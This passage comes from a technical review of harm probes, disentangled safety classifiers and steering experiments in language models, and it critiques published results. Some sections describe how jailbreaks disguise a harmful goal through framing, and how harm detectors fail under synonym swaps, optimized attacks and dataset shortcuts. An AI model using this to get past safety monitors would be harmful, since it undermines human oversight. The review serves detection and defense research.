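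Orthogonality might matter more in CARE, which trains both parts together. CARE also scales each direction to length 1, while the post-hoc baseline doesn't. Separating these influences would require a version of CARE without the orthogonality constraint, which Karlekar and colleagues don't report. They do report that dropping the loss that trains each residual to predict the label by itself lowered the shared direction's average accuracy on validation data from 83.5 to 79.4 percent. CARE's uniqueness proposition requires positive weights on both losses, but tuning chose such weights in only three of the ten settings, so the proposition can't explain most of the results.

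### A test with random environment labels

A robustness check in the same paper raises another question about where the gain comes from. Karlekar and colleagues retrained CARE on the grammar task after randomly flipping some of the environment labels. In the most extreme version, they flipped half the labels within every combination of concept and environment, so the labels carried no information.

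Randomizing the environment labels barely hurt the shared direction. On reversed data, its accuracy fell from 77.6 to 75.0 percent for Ministral-3B and rose from 83.5 to 88.0 percent for GPT-2. Karlekar and colleagues consider this stability expected, because the shared direction captures whatever transfers between environments. But CARE can't sort content by environment without correct environment labels, so something else must have made the shared direction robust in these two cases.

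One possible explanation is that any second direction helps. The residuals may absorb the strongest clue, which in this task is the type of sentence, and the orthogonality constraint may then keep the shared direction away from it. The combined probe for Ministral-3B fits this explanation, since it scored 5.1 percent on reversed data even with random labels and so was still following the type of sentence. If the explanation is right, orthogonality during training helps somewhat, but by steering the shared direction away from a misleading feature rather than by giving each environment its own content.

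### What the refusal residual had learned

In the table, adding the residual to CARE's shared direction cuts accuracy under reversed correlation from 81.5 to 43.4 percent. This suggests that the residual doesn't hold real information about how harm appears in disguised or direct prompts, because adding such information should have helped.

The published scores are enough to work out where the damage occurs. Call a prompt typical if its style matches its label in the usual way (harmless and direct, or harmful and disguised) and atypical otherwise. Let $a$ be a probe's accuracy on typical prompts and $m$ its accuracy on atypical ones. If these two accuracies stay the same across test sets, the scores on usual and reversed data are

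$$0.95a + 0.05m \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05a + 0.95m .$$

Solving for CARE's shared direction gives scores of about 92 percent on typical prompts and 81 percent on atypical ones. With the residual, the scores are nearly 100 and 40 percent. The solution also predicts the scores on uncorrelated data to within about half a percentage point, so the assumption seems reasonable.

The residual therefore made the probe almost perfect on typical prompts and worse than chance on atypical ones. The residual had probably learned the usual label for each style, so it pushed direct prompts toward "harmless" and disguised prompts toward "harmful". This rule fit most of the training data, because only about 25 of the 500 prompts were atypical. A residual has no constant term to shift the verdict, but it can get the same effect by pointing along a direction in which all activations have similar values.

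The same pattern is starker in Ministral-3B on grammar. Its shared direction scored 79.4 percent on reversed data. With the residual, the scores were 93.3 percent on usual data, 50.0 percent on uncorrelated data and 6.1 percent on reversed data, almost exactly what guessing from the type of sentence would give.

A model-specific adapter in LS-Guard could easily learn the equivalent, because subject models differ in how often they give unsafe responses. The effect is hard to notice in ordinary validation. Karlekar and colleagues drew their validation data from the training distribution, where the residual improves accuracy. The failure appears only when the correlation changes.

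Residuals sometimes improved accuracy. For GPT-2, they raised it by about 1.5 points on reversed grammar data, and from 61.5 to 68.0 percent on toxicity at layer 9 when all groups were equally common. For Ministral-3B, however, they lowered accuracy on toxicity from 83.1 to 73.8 percent.

The refusal residual for Gemma-2B did seem useful for steering. Karlekar and colleagues pushed activations toward the opposite label and compared the probabilities of two opening phrases, one a refusal and one compliant. On reversed data, pushing along the shared and residual directions together changed the model's preference more than pushing along the shared direction alone. But they used the same strength for each direction, which made the combined push about 41 percent longer, and some of the extra effect may come from that added length.

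### Exchanging the residuals

A swap test examines the residuals more directly by giving each example the residual from a different environment. The swap cost is the resulting loss of accuracy. If each residual holds something needed for classification in its own environment, accuracy should fall after the swap.

Karlekar and colleagues ran this test on semi-synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They used real GPT-2 activations as background noise and added signals along directions they chose. In each of four regimes, they trained the probes with a strong correlation between environment and label, then tested them with the correlation reversed.

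| Regime | Where the label signal lies | Swap cost for CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Shared only | One shared direction; differences between environments are irrelevant | Near zero |
| Mixed | The shared direction and a perpendicular one for each environment | Small |
| Hard mixed | The shared direction and environment directions that partly oppose it | Large |
| Environment-specific | Conflicting directions, with no useful shared one | Large |

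The swap cost follows the true importance of the residuals, which supports both CARE and the test. In the hard mixed regime, the true directions are far from perpendicular, since each environment's direction has a cosine of −0.8 with the shared one. If the shared direction is (1, 0), an environment's direction might be (−0.8, 0.6), and only the 0.6 is perpendicular to the shared part. An orthogonal residual can therefore represent just 36 percent of the true direction's squared length.

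CARE was still more than 99 percent accurate in this regime, compared with 95.8 percent for the best single direction. Karlekar and colleagues correctly conclude that the residual remains useful when the true directions are not orthogonal. But accuracy depends on the sum of the two parts, which can be right even when neither part matches its true counterpart. They report accuracies for this experiment but not the angles between learned and true directions. The post-hoc baseline scored 99.5 percent, so high accuracy is not unique to CARE's split.

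A swap that barely changes performance is also ambiguous, because the residuals could hold nothing or could all hold the same thing. If every model-specific adapter in a classifier had its own copy of the features for self-harm, exchanging adapters would not affect performance, even though the adapters would be full of general features.

If a residual has learned only the usual label for its environment, swapping it would lower accuracy on data with the usual correlation, which could look like evidence of a real weakness specific to that environment. On reversed data, swapping it would raise accuracy. A probe that relied entirely on such residuals would go from 5 percent correct to 95 percent, a gain of 90 points. A swap test is therefore more informative when run on both kinds of data.

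Karlekar and colleagues did not run the test on the real refusal data, so the account of what that residual learned is still an inference. The semi-synthetic data may also understate the problem, because they centered the GPT-2 activations, which removes one way a residual can act as a fixed shift.

### Recovering what an adversary seemed to remove

Swap tests measure how much a part affects the verdict. A part can also carry information that the verdict doesn't currently use, and detecting that information requires a probe. The history of adversarial training shows why the probe should be trained from scratch.

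Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. During training, an adversary like the one in Liu, Qiu and Huang's review classifiers learned to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal representation. The adversary's accuracy ended at about 50 percent, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on the same prediction task, using the same architecture and data as the adversary.

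| Task and attribute | New classifier, network trained without adversary | New classifier, network trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, more for race than for gender or age, but never all of it. On tweets that neither the network nor the adversary had seen, the new classifier did slightly better still, at 59.7 percent for race and sentiment. Information may remain because the network is trained only against the current state of the adversary. The network can defeat that adversary by changing how it encodes an attribute, and a classifier trained afterward can learn the final encoding. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once, but none of these removed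 all the information.

They also found that information leaks more when it helps with the task. In one experiment without an adversary, they made 80 percent of one sentiment class come from one racial group and 80 percent of the other class from the other group. A new classifier's accuracy at predicting race rose from 64.5 to 73.5 percent, even though they trained and tested it on balanced data. Safety data are often unbalanced in a similar way, so a shared component can improve at its task by encoding which subject model wrote a response.

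### A text sanitizer with a shared and a private part

A recent audit found much less leakage. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes DiSan, a system that rewrites documents so organizations can share them without revealing private details. DiSan splits the encoded document into a "role" part, meant for content that is safe to share, and a "style" part, meant for traces of the source. A penalty on the squared cosine between the two parts' average activations pushes them toward orthogonality.

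Liu and colleagues simulated seven organizations with synthetic financial documents and trained a new classifier to identify the source from each part. It was right 18 percent of the time with the role part and 89 percent of the time with the style part, compared with 14 percent by chance. The 18 percent may overstate what the classifier recovered from the role part, because its F1 for that part, averaged over the seven sources, was 0.05. A classifier that always named the same source and was right 18 percent of the time would score about 0.04.

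It is tempting to credit the orthogonality penalty, as Liu and colleagues do. Their own ablation suggests a smaller role for it.

| Version of DiSan | Source accuracy, role part | Source accuracy, style part |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.7% | 87.4% |
| Without orthogonality penalty | 33.8% | 87.5% |

These figures for the full system differ from the 18 and 89 percent in the main audit, and the paper doesn't explain why. Without the penalty, the role part reveals the source slightly more often and the style part reveals it exactly as often, so most of the gap between the parts remains.

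The adversary is a more likely cause. DiSan uses gradient reversal, the technique Elazar and Goldberg tested, to make the source hard to predict from the role part, but does not do this for the style part. Liu and colleagues do not report a version without the adversary, so its exact contribution is unknown.

The penalty had a larger effect on the rewritten text. Without it, the number of personal details per passage, such as names and account numbers, rose from 0.13 to 0.97, and the share of final answers that exposed at least one rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The penalty may well have helped DiSan keep personal details out of its rewrites. But personal details and source identity are different kinds of information, so this doesn't explain the attribution results.

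If the role part reveals almost nothing about a document's source, as its low score suggests, some of the document's content has probably moved to the style part. The simulated organizations differ mainly in the types of document they hold, such as supply-chain agreements or financial forecasts. A part that preserved content should therefore reveal the document type, which is nearly enough to identify the source. The rewritten text supports this, because a classifier could still identify its source with an F1 of 0.89, against 0.90 for the original text. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to the document types, which the decoder can get from the style part because it receives both parts.

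The DiSan audit tested both parts for information about the source but tested neither for content. The same omission would be serious in a safety classifier, because researchers could show that the shared component doesn't reveal the subject model and still not know whether the model-specific components contain general features of harm.

DiSan lowered the F1 for identifying authors by word frequency from 0.825 to 0.221 on real emails from seven Enron employees, whose styles differ naturally. For someone who wants to share text, this drop matters more than what the internal parts contain.

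### Separating a prompt's goal from its framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) applies a similar design to a safety problem. Many jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only its framing, for example by presenting the request as fiction. The paper's method, ReDAct, turns a frozen language model's activations into one vector for the goal and another for the framing.

ReDAct learns what belongs in its goal and framing vectors largely from its training data. Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write harmful and benign prompts that express the same goal in different framings or use the same framing for different goals. They formed about 87,000 same-goal pairs and 89,000 same-framing pairs from 6,269 prompts. A contrastive loss pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and pushes apart those of prompts with different goals. It does the same for framing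 vectors. Further terms penalize the squared dot product of a prompt's goal and framing vectors and require the two to reconstruct the original activations. Gradient reversal discourages the goal vector from carrying information about framing, and vice versa.

Farzam and colleagues measured the result with $\eta^2$, the share of a vector's variance explained by a prompt's goal or framing. The values for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

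| | Goal vector | Framing vector |
|---|---|---|
| Association with goal | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Association with framing | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Each vector is more strongly associated with its own factor, but for the framing vector the difference is small. For Mistral-7B the paper gives two sets of figures, and in one the framing vector is slightly more associated with goal (0.26) than with framing (0.25). Farzam and colleagues compare ReDAct with a randomly initialized version but not with one that lacks the orthogonality term, so the effect of that term is unknown.

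A framing vector can also leak a great deal about the goal even with an association of 0.18. For example, if the vector had 100 independent, normally distributed dimensions, each with an $\eta^2$ of 0.18 for goal, a classifier that combined them could tell two typical goals apart more than 99.9 percent of the time. Training a new probe to predict the goal from the framing vector would measure this leakage directly.

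Farzam and colleagues give two sensible reasons for not wanting zero leakage. Too strong a penalty could make each vector worse at representing its own factor and make it harder to reconstruct the activations. It could also remove information about how goal and framing interact, which a jailbreak detector may need. They add that zero leakage is impossible because many combinations of goal and framing would make incoherent prompts, so the two vectors must remain linked.

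This last argument confuses orthogonality with independence. Farzam and colleagues define leakage as the average squared dot product of the two vectors. This would be zero if the vectors used different coordinates, however closely the goals and framings were linked, and the vectors could still reconstruct the activations if they had enough dimensions. The argument does show that the two vectors can't be statistically independent, which is a good reason not to expect complete disentanglement from such data.

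The framing vector was useful for defense despite the leakage. Farzam and colleagues trained a detector on the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts, and it flags prompts whose vectors deviate too far from those. When they chose the best layer for each language model, the detector's accuracy ranged from 74 to 94 percent across eight models, and it beat JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, on all of them.

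The paper argues that the detector should handle new kinds of goals well because it relies on framing. In tests of eight models and two versions of the detector, using categories of goals absent from the benign reference set, accuracy fell in nine cases and rose in seven. The largest fall was from 94 to 65 percent, for Qwen2.5-7B. Information about goals in the framing vector could cause such a fall, though the new categories may also have come with unfamiliar framings.

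## What probes for harm can and cannot show

A probe for harm would almost certainly succeed on the shared component of a two-part safety classifier, because probes detect harm in nearly every language model that researchers have tried, including one that had hardly begun training. The result would mean little unless an auditor also knew what else the probe could have picked up and whether the same kind of probe would also succeed on the model-specific component.

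### How a harm probe works

To train a harm probe, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through a frozen language model and records the activations at one layer. Each prompt produces a list of activations for every token, which the researcher reduces to a single list, for example by keeping only the last token's. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the harmless prompts from those of the harmful ones to get a harm direction. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also produce a direction but compute it differently. LDA, for instance, accounts for activations that vary together among prompts with the same label.

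A detector scores each prompt and flags those above a threshold. AUROC, a common measure, evaluates the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts when the threshold is set to flag few harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.939 for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, ShieldGemma caught only 30.4 percent of the harmful ones.

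A good probe score shows that the activations contain information about harm. This is a weak finding, because the network computes its activations from the prompt, and a complex enough probe can extract almost any information in the prompt. Later layers may not use that information at all.

A probe for one concept can also succeed by detecting a different one. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes a search for arithmetic concepts, such as a digit of the answer, in three language models. Probes decoded 1,445 of the 1,620 candidates. For most pairs of concepts, the probes' subspaces overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the concepts depend on the same digits.

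### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe had to memorize the tags. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

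| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and could memorize far more. Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo in which the layers that process context were untrained. A linear probe scored 96.3 percent on this version and 96.6 percent on the second layer of the trained network. The probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the version with untrained layers and 31.4 on the trained network.

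But control accuracy depends on more than the probe's ability. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.5 percent on random tags. This made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representations contribute nothing to learning random tags.

Random word tags don't carry over directly to harm, which is a property of a whole text. A control for harm has to target whatever shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn how often each position succeeds but nothing about individual states. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained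 on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC.

The obvious shortcut for a harm probe on a safety classifier is to identify which subject model wrote the response. Shuffling the harm labels among responses from the same subject model would preserve each model's rate of unsafe responses and remove any other link between text and label. If a probe trained on the original labels performs only slightly better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it has mostly learned which models produce unsafe responses more often.

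### When no linear probe can succeed

*LEACE* (2023) shows that if harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activations, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimizes. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess, the averages must be equal.

The first half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which makes the average loss on a class at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear probe's average prediction depends only on the average activations. If both classes have the same average activations, the probe's average prediction is the same for both, and always guessing that value would do at least as well as the probe.

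A nonlinear probe may still succeed. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but multiplying the two numbers in each activation gives 1 for the harmful prompts and −1 for the harmless ones. *LEACE* includes a conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

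*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even linear scores can remain informative when measured by AUROC. Suppose four harmful prompts score 1, 1, 1 and −3, while every harmless prompt scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one three times in four, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The subject models' averages can also match overall but differ within each label. Suppose one model's responses have a value of +1 along some direction when harmful and −1 when harmless, and another model's responses do the reverse. If half of each model's responses are harmful, both models average 0, and a linear probe can't use this direction to tell them apart. Among harmful responses alone, a probe can use it to tell them apart perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing information overall from erasing it within each label.

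LEACE is also a method for making the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. If $\delta$ is the difference between two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, its formula for two classes simplifies to

$$x' = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta} .$$

The change lies along $\delta$, but its size depends on the reading along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is usually a different direction. So the best eraser is generally not an orthogonal projection. If mentions of weapons and injuries are correlated as in the earlier example (variance 1, covariance 0.9), and only mentions of weapons differ on average between harmful and harmless prompts, then $\delta$ lies along (1, 0) and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ lies along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away. LDA would give the second direction and a difference of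 averages would give the first, so two standard methods would give quite different harm directions from the same data.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature can be almost perpendicular to a direction that reads it, and that different features can have nearly the same probe direction. (Neither can happen if all the representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1.) The angle between two probes is therefore an unreliable guide to whether they read the same feature.

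Erasing the information a probe finds can help show whether the network uses it. One experiment in *LEACE* erased information about parts of speech from one layer at a time in BERT, another early language model. This changed predictions only mildly at layers up to 8 and harmed them most at layer 11. Earlier research found that probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where information is easiest to read need not be the one the network depends on most for it. In another experiment, erasing the information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, which is good evidence that LLaMA uses the information.

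### Stable harm directions that are not unique

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested whether harm directions depend on the sample of prompts. They used LDA to find these directions in the last token's activations in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted directions on five random 80 percent subsets of the data and compared them. The average cosine similarity was between 0.972 and 0.994 at every layer they reported, which corresponds to angles of roughly 6 to 14 degrees. They conclude that the directions reflect real geometric structure, not sampling noise.

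Two random samples of 80 percent share about four-fifths of their prompts, which makes a high cosine between their directions easier to get. Even if harmful and harmless prompts didn't differ, the mean-difference directions from two such samples would have a cosine of about 0.8, because they would share most of their noise. The baseline for LDA is harder to calculate, but it may also be well above 0. A cosine of 0.97 is still decent evidence that more prompts of the same kind would give nearly the same direction.

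Llorente-Saguer instead changed how activations were extracted, and got a very different direction. In the main experiment, which covered 12 small language models, Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction to 100 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The average AUROC was 0.982. Llorente-Saguer then compared two extraction protocols on the four instruction-tuned models. One keeps the last token's activations, and the other, max pooling, takes the highest value of each activation across the prompt's tokens.

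| Protocol used to fit the direction | AUROC, same protocol | AUROC, other protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Last token | 0.991 | 0.940 |

The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, although both detected harm almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer also deleted the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 with last-token activations but changed by no more than 0.02 with max pooling.

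These results are compatible with Mohammad and Bayazıt's. Their splits all used the same protocol, so they show that one way of looking for a harm direction keeps finding the same direction, but they can't show that it is the only one. The shared and model-specific components of a two-part classifier could therefore use nearly perpendicular directions and both detect harm in general.

It is less clear whether the two protocols find two features or two views of one feature, and Llorente-Saguer does not settle the question. Max pooling is nonlinear and can combine values from different tokens, so the two directions don't apply to quite the same kind of vector. The directions are 73 degrees apart, which is closer than random directions would typically be. Their cosine is 0.29, whereas random directions in these models typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

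The deletion experiment also illustrates the loophole in AUROC. Deleting the mean-difference direction makes the class averages equal on the training prompts, so logistic regression on those prompts would learn nothing. But Llorente-Saguer fitted the new probes by maximizing a smooth version of AUROC, and with last-token activations their AUROC still averaged well above 0.5. (The paper's results for what seems to be the same test average 0.71 in one place and 0.78 in another.) Some of this performance may come from test prompts in other datasets, where the class averages may still differ.

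### Words and formats that stand in for harm

A direction can be stable because it follows a stable flaw in the data. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a punctuation mark, but only about one in a thousand Alpaca prompts does. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99 before Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. Its classifications would have been just as consistent across random splits.

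In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on the last token's activations at the last layer, using Alpaca for harmless prompts and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions for harmful ones. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models.

| Test prompts | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
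|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 99.2–100.0% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes classified most of the new harmful prompts as harmless. Format is a likely reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist of instructions. A probe could do very well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions, and then classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

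Wang and colleagues ran several tests of this kind of explanation. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84 and 100 percent on held-out prompts from the training datasets, mostly above 95. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar, so that a request for how to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned prompts correctly, flagging the rest as harmful. In the cases where GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

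These results are strong evidence that the probes relied on wording and format, but they don't show that the networks lack better information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. The training data also lacked harmless prompts in the format of harmful ones, so a probe could rely on format and still make hardly any errors in training.

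The near-zero accuracies also depend on a fixed threshold. If a new dataset lowers every prompt's score, accuracy on harmful prompts can fall to near zero even though they still score higher than harmless ones. This may partly explain why Llorente-Saguer's directions did much better on HarmBench, where they were measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, and averaged at least 0.961. Those directions also came from AdvBench, whose prompts probably resemble HarmBench's more closely.

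More recent results are mixed. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), replacing words with synonyms lowered the AUROC of harm probes by only 0.7 points, and in most settings the probes beat a classifier based on words alone by at least 10 points. But a stronger, optimized attack lowered their scores by 50.6 points on average. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports a clear advantage over word-based classification on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent dataset, where the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another.

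### Harm directions before a network has learned anything

Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions in OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, across 39 checkpoints from the start of training to the finished model. They computed mean-difference directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations. Their report is exploratory, and the forum LessWrong rejected it automatically, so it deserves less weight than the other studies.

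AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the network's weights were almost random. A random network has no representation of harm, but different words still produce different activations, and a probe can use those differences. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary, early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. AUROC on the rewritten prompts rose during training and was high by the final checkpoints, which suggests that the trained network represents something beyond particular words.

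The directions for the seven kinds of harm never merged into one. Violence, drugs, financial crime and other nonviolent crime stayed fairly close together, and privacy remained the furthest from the rest. The same broad pattern was visible at the first checkpoint, so at least some of it probably reflects vocabulary that the datasets share. This weakens the pattern as evidence for a shared harm component with more specific parts around it.

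When the analysis was repeated 20 times with randomly assigned labels, the average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But individual runs at later checkpoints were sometimes far above or below 0.5, so a single run with random labels is a poor control.

### Probing both parts for both factors

In a classifier like LS-Guard, the shared and model-specific components may each hold information about harm and about the subject model. A harm probe on the shared component tests only one of these four possibilities, and a full audit would test them all. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses a similar design, scoring each probe on other concepts' labels as well as its own. If the concepts are unrelated, a probe should do well on its own labels and no better than chance on the others.

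Harm and a subject model's weaknesses are related, so a component that held only model-specific features could still predict harm better than chance. A more informative test is to run one component on responses from other subject models. If Claude's adapter detects harm in Mistral's responses as well as it does in Claude's, it probably holds general features of harm.

The probe should use only the adapter's own output, $BAx$, because a layer's full output includes whatever the frozen model already encodes about harm. The adapter's output still needs a baseline, because $A$ computes its dot products from activations that already contain information about harm. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, a single random direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, with its sign reversed where necessary. An adapter of rank 16 with random weights could combine sixteen such directions, so a trained adapter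 should have to outperform it.

A probe for the subject model can also mislead if the researcher pools the outputs of the six model-specific adapters, each run on its own model's responses. Because the orthogonality penalty makes the adapters write to different directions, the probe could identify the subject model almost perfectly from the adapter used, without relying on anything in the text. To avoid this, the researcher has to run responses from all six subject models through the same adapter, with equal shares of harmful and harmless responses from each model.

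## Interventions on orthogonal harm directions

Steering tests how a network uses a direction, which a probe can't show. A researcher adds a vector to the activations and measures the changes in later layers and in the output. For a two-part classifier, the most relevant vectors are those orthogonal to general harm. If orthogonal parts worked independently, adding such a vector would not affect how the network handles general harm.

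### Removing general harm from eleven categories

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues at KAIST (2026) ran this test on the chat models Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 11 categories of harm, including malware, fraud and adult content, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, with similar topics and wording. One pair, for example, contains a question about how to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and the same question about tomatoes. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

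The average difference in activations between a category's harmful and harmless prompts gives a category vector $v_c$ at each layer. Another 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all the categories, give a general harm vector $v_g$. Park and colleagues then removed the part of each category vector that lies along the general one:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c - \frac{v_c\cdot v_g}{v_g\cdot v_g}\,v_g .$$

They call the remainder $\tilde v_c$ a category residual. It is exactly orthogonal to $v_g$ at every layer. They took the activations from the last token of the user's request, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds a harm direction distinct from the refusal direction.

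### Harmless requests that start to look harmful

In the first experiment, Park and colleagues gave each model a harmless instruction and asked whether the instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. They added a category residual to the instruction's activations and counted how often the answer changed to "Certainly". They adapted this test from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which used it because judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite answers. A vector that only made the model more inclined to refuse would make "No" more likely.

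The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects, and the other five categories had little or none. In the second experiment, the researchers steered the models on harmless instructions and counted refusals, identified by phrases such as "I'm sorry". Some residuals made the models refuse requests they had answered before.

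The table shows how well each pair of models agreed on the ranking of the 11 categories, as Spearman correlations.

| Models | Harm judgments | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The agreement on harm judgments is strong even for a sample of 11. The refusal correlations are less certain. The lowest is 0.59, with an approximate 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.88, so it is hard to say how much less the models agree about refusals.

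Within a model, a residual's effect on harm judgments also differed from its effect on refusals. In Qwen, the hate residual raised harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0 percent of cases. The illegal-activity residual raised harm judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1 percent. These figures are consistent with a sample of 99 prompts, in which case the illegal-activity effects would differ by only two prompts, five against seven. The gap for the hate residual is far too large to be due to chance.

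Park and colleagues didn't test random vectors in these two experiments, but they scaled all the residuals within each model to the same length. Five of the residuals had little effect, so length alone can't explain the large effects, such as making a model answer "Certainly".

A more serious concern is that the residuals may represent topic rather than harm. The cannabis and tomato prompts differ in little besides harm, but in a sample pair for adult content, the harmful prompt asks for a pornographic screenplay and the harmless one for a romantic drama, so they differ in sexual content as well as harm. A residual that represents only sexual content could still lead a model to answer that a request might cause harm. Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals represent harmfulness beyond the meaning of the category, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

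They also injected the residuals at every layer. Each injection was orthogonal to the general harm direction at its own layer, but later layers also received the effects of earlier injections after the network had processed them. The residual may have signaled harm by itself, or later layers may have converted it into the general harm direction.

### How an orthogonal push becomes general harm

The third experiment tested for this conversion. Park and colleagues injected a residual at a single layer, at the last token of a harmless request, and measured the cosine between the activations and the general harm vector at every later layer. The injected vector was 20, 40 or 60 percent as long as the activations. As a control, they injected five random directions, also orthogonal to the general harm vector at that layer.

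The control matters because adding any long vector changes cosines. Suppose the activations for a harmless request have a cosine of −0.20 with the general harm direction. Adding a vector that is 60 percent as long as the activations, and perpendicular to both the activations and the general harm direction, makes the activations about 17 percent longer. The cosine rises to −0.17, although the projection onto the general harm direction is unchanged.

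Most category residuals raised later alignment with general harm more than the random directions did. The effect was usually largest for injections in the middle to later layers, and it increased with injection strength. It replicated on a second set of 100 harmless prompts, as did the results of the first two experiments.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let general harm be the direction (1, 0) and a category residual the direction (0, 1), and suppose a later layer multiplies its input by

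$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This layer maps (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0), so two orthogonal inputs produce outputs along the same direction. Adding 2 along the residual direction does not change the general-harm reading at the injection point, but raises it by 1 after the layer.

In general, if $g'$ is the general harm direction after the layer, adding a vector $r$ before it changes the later reading by

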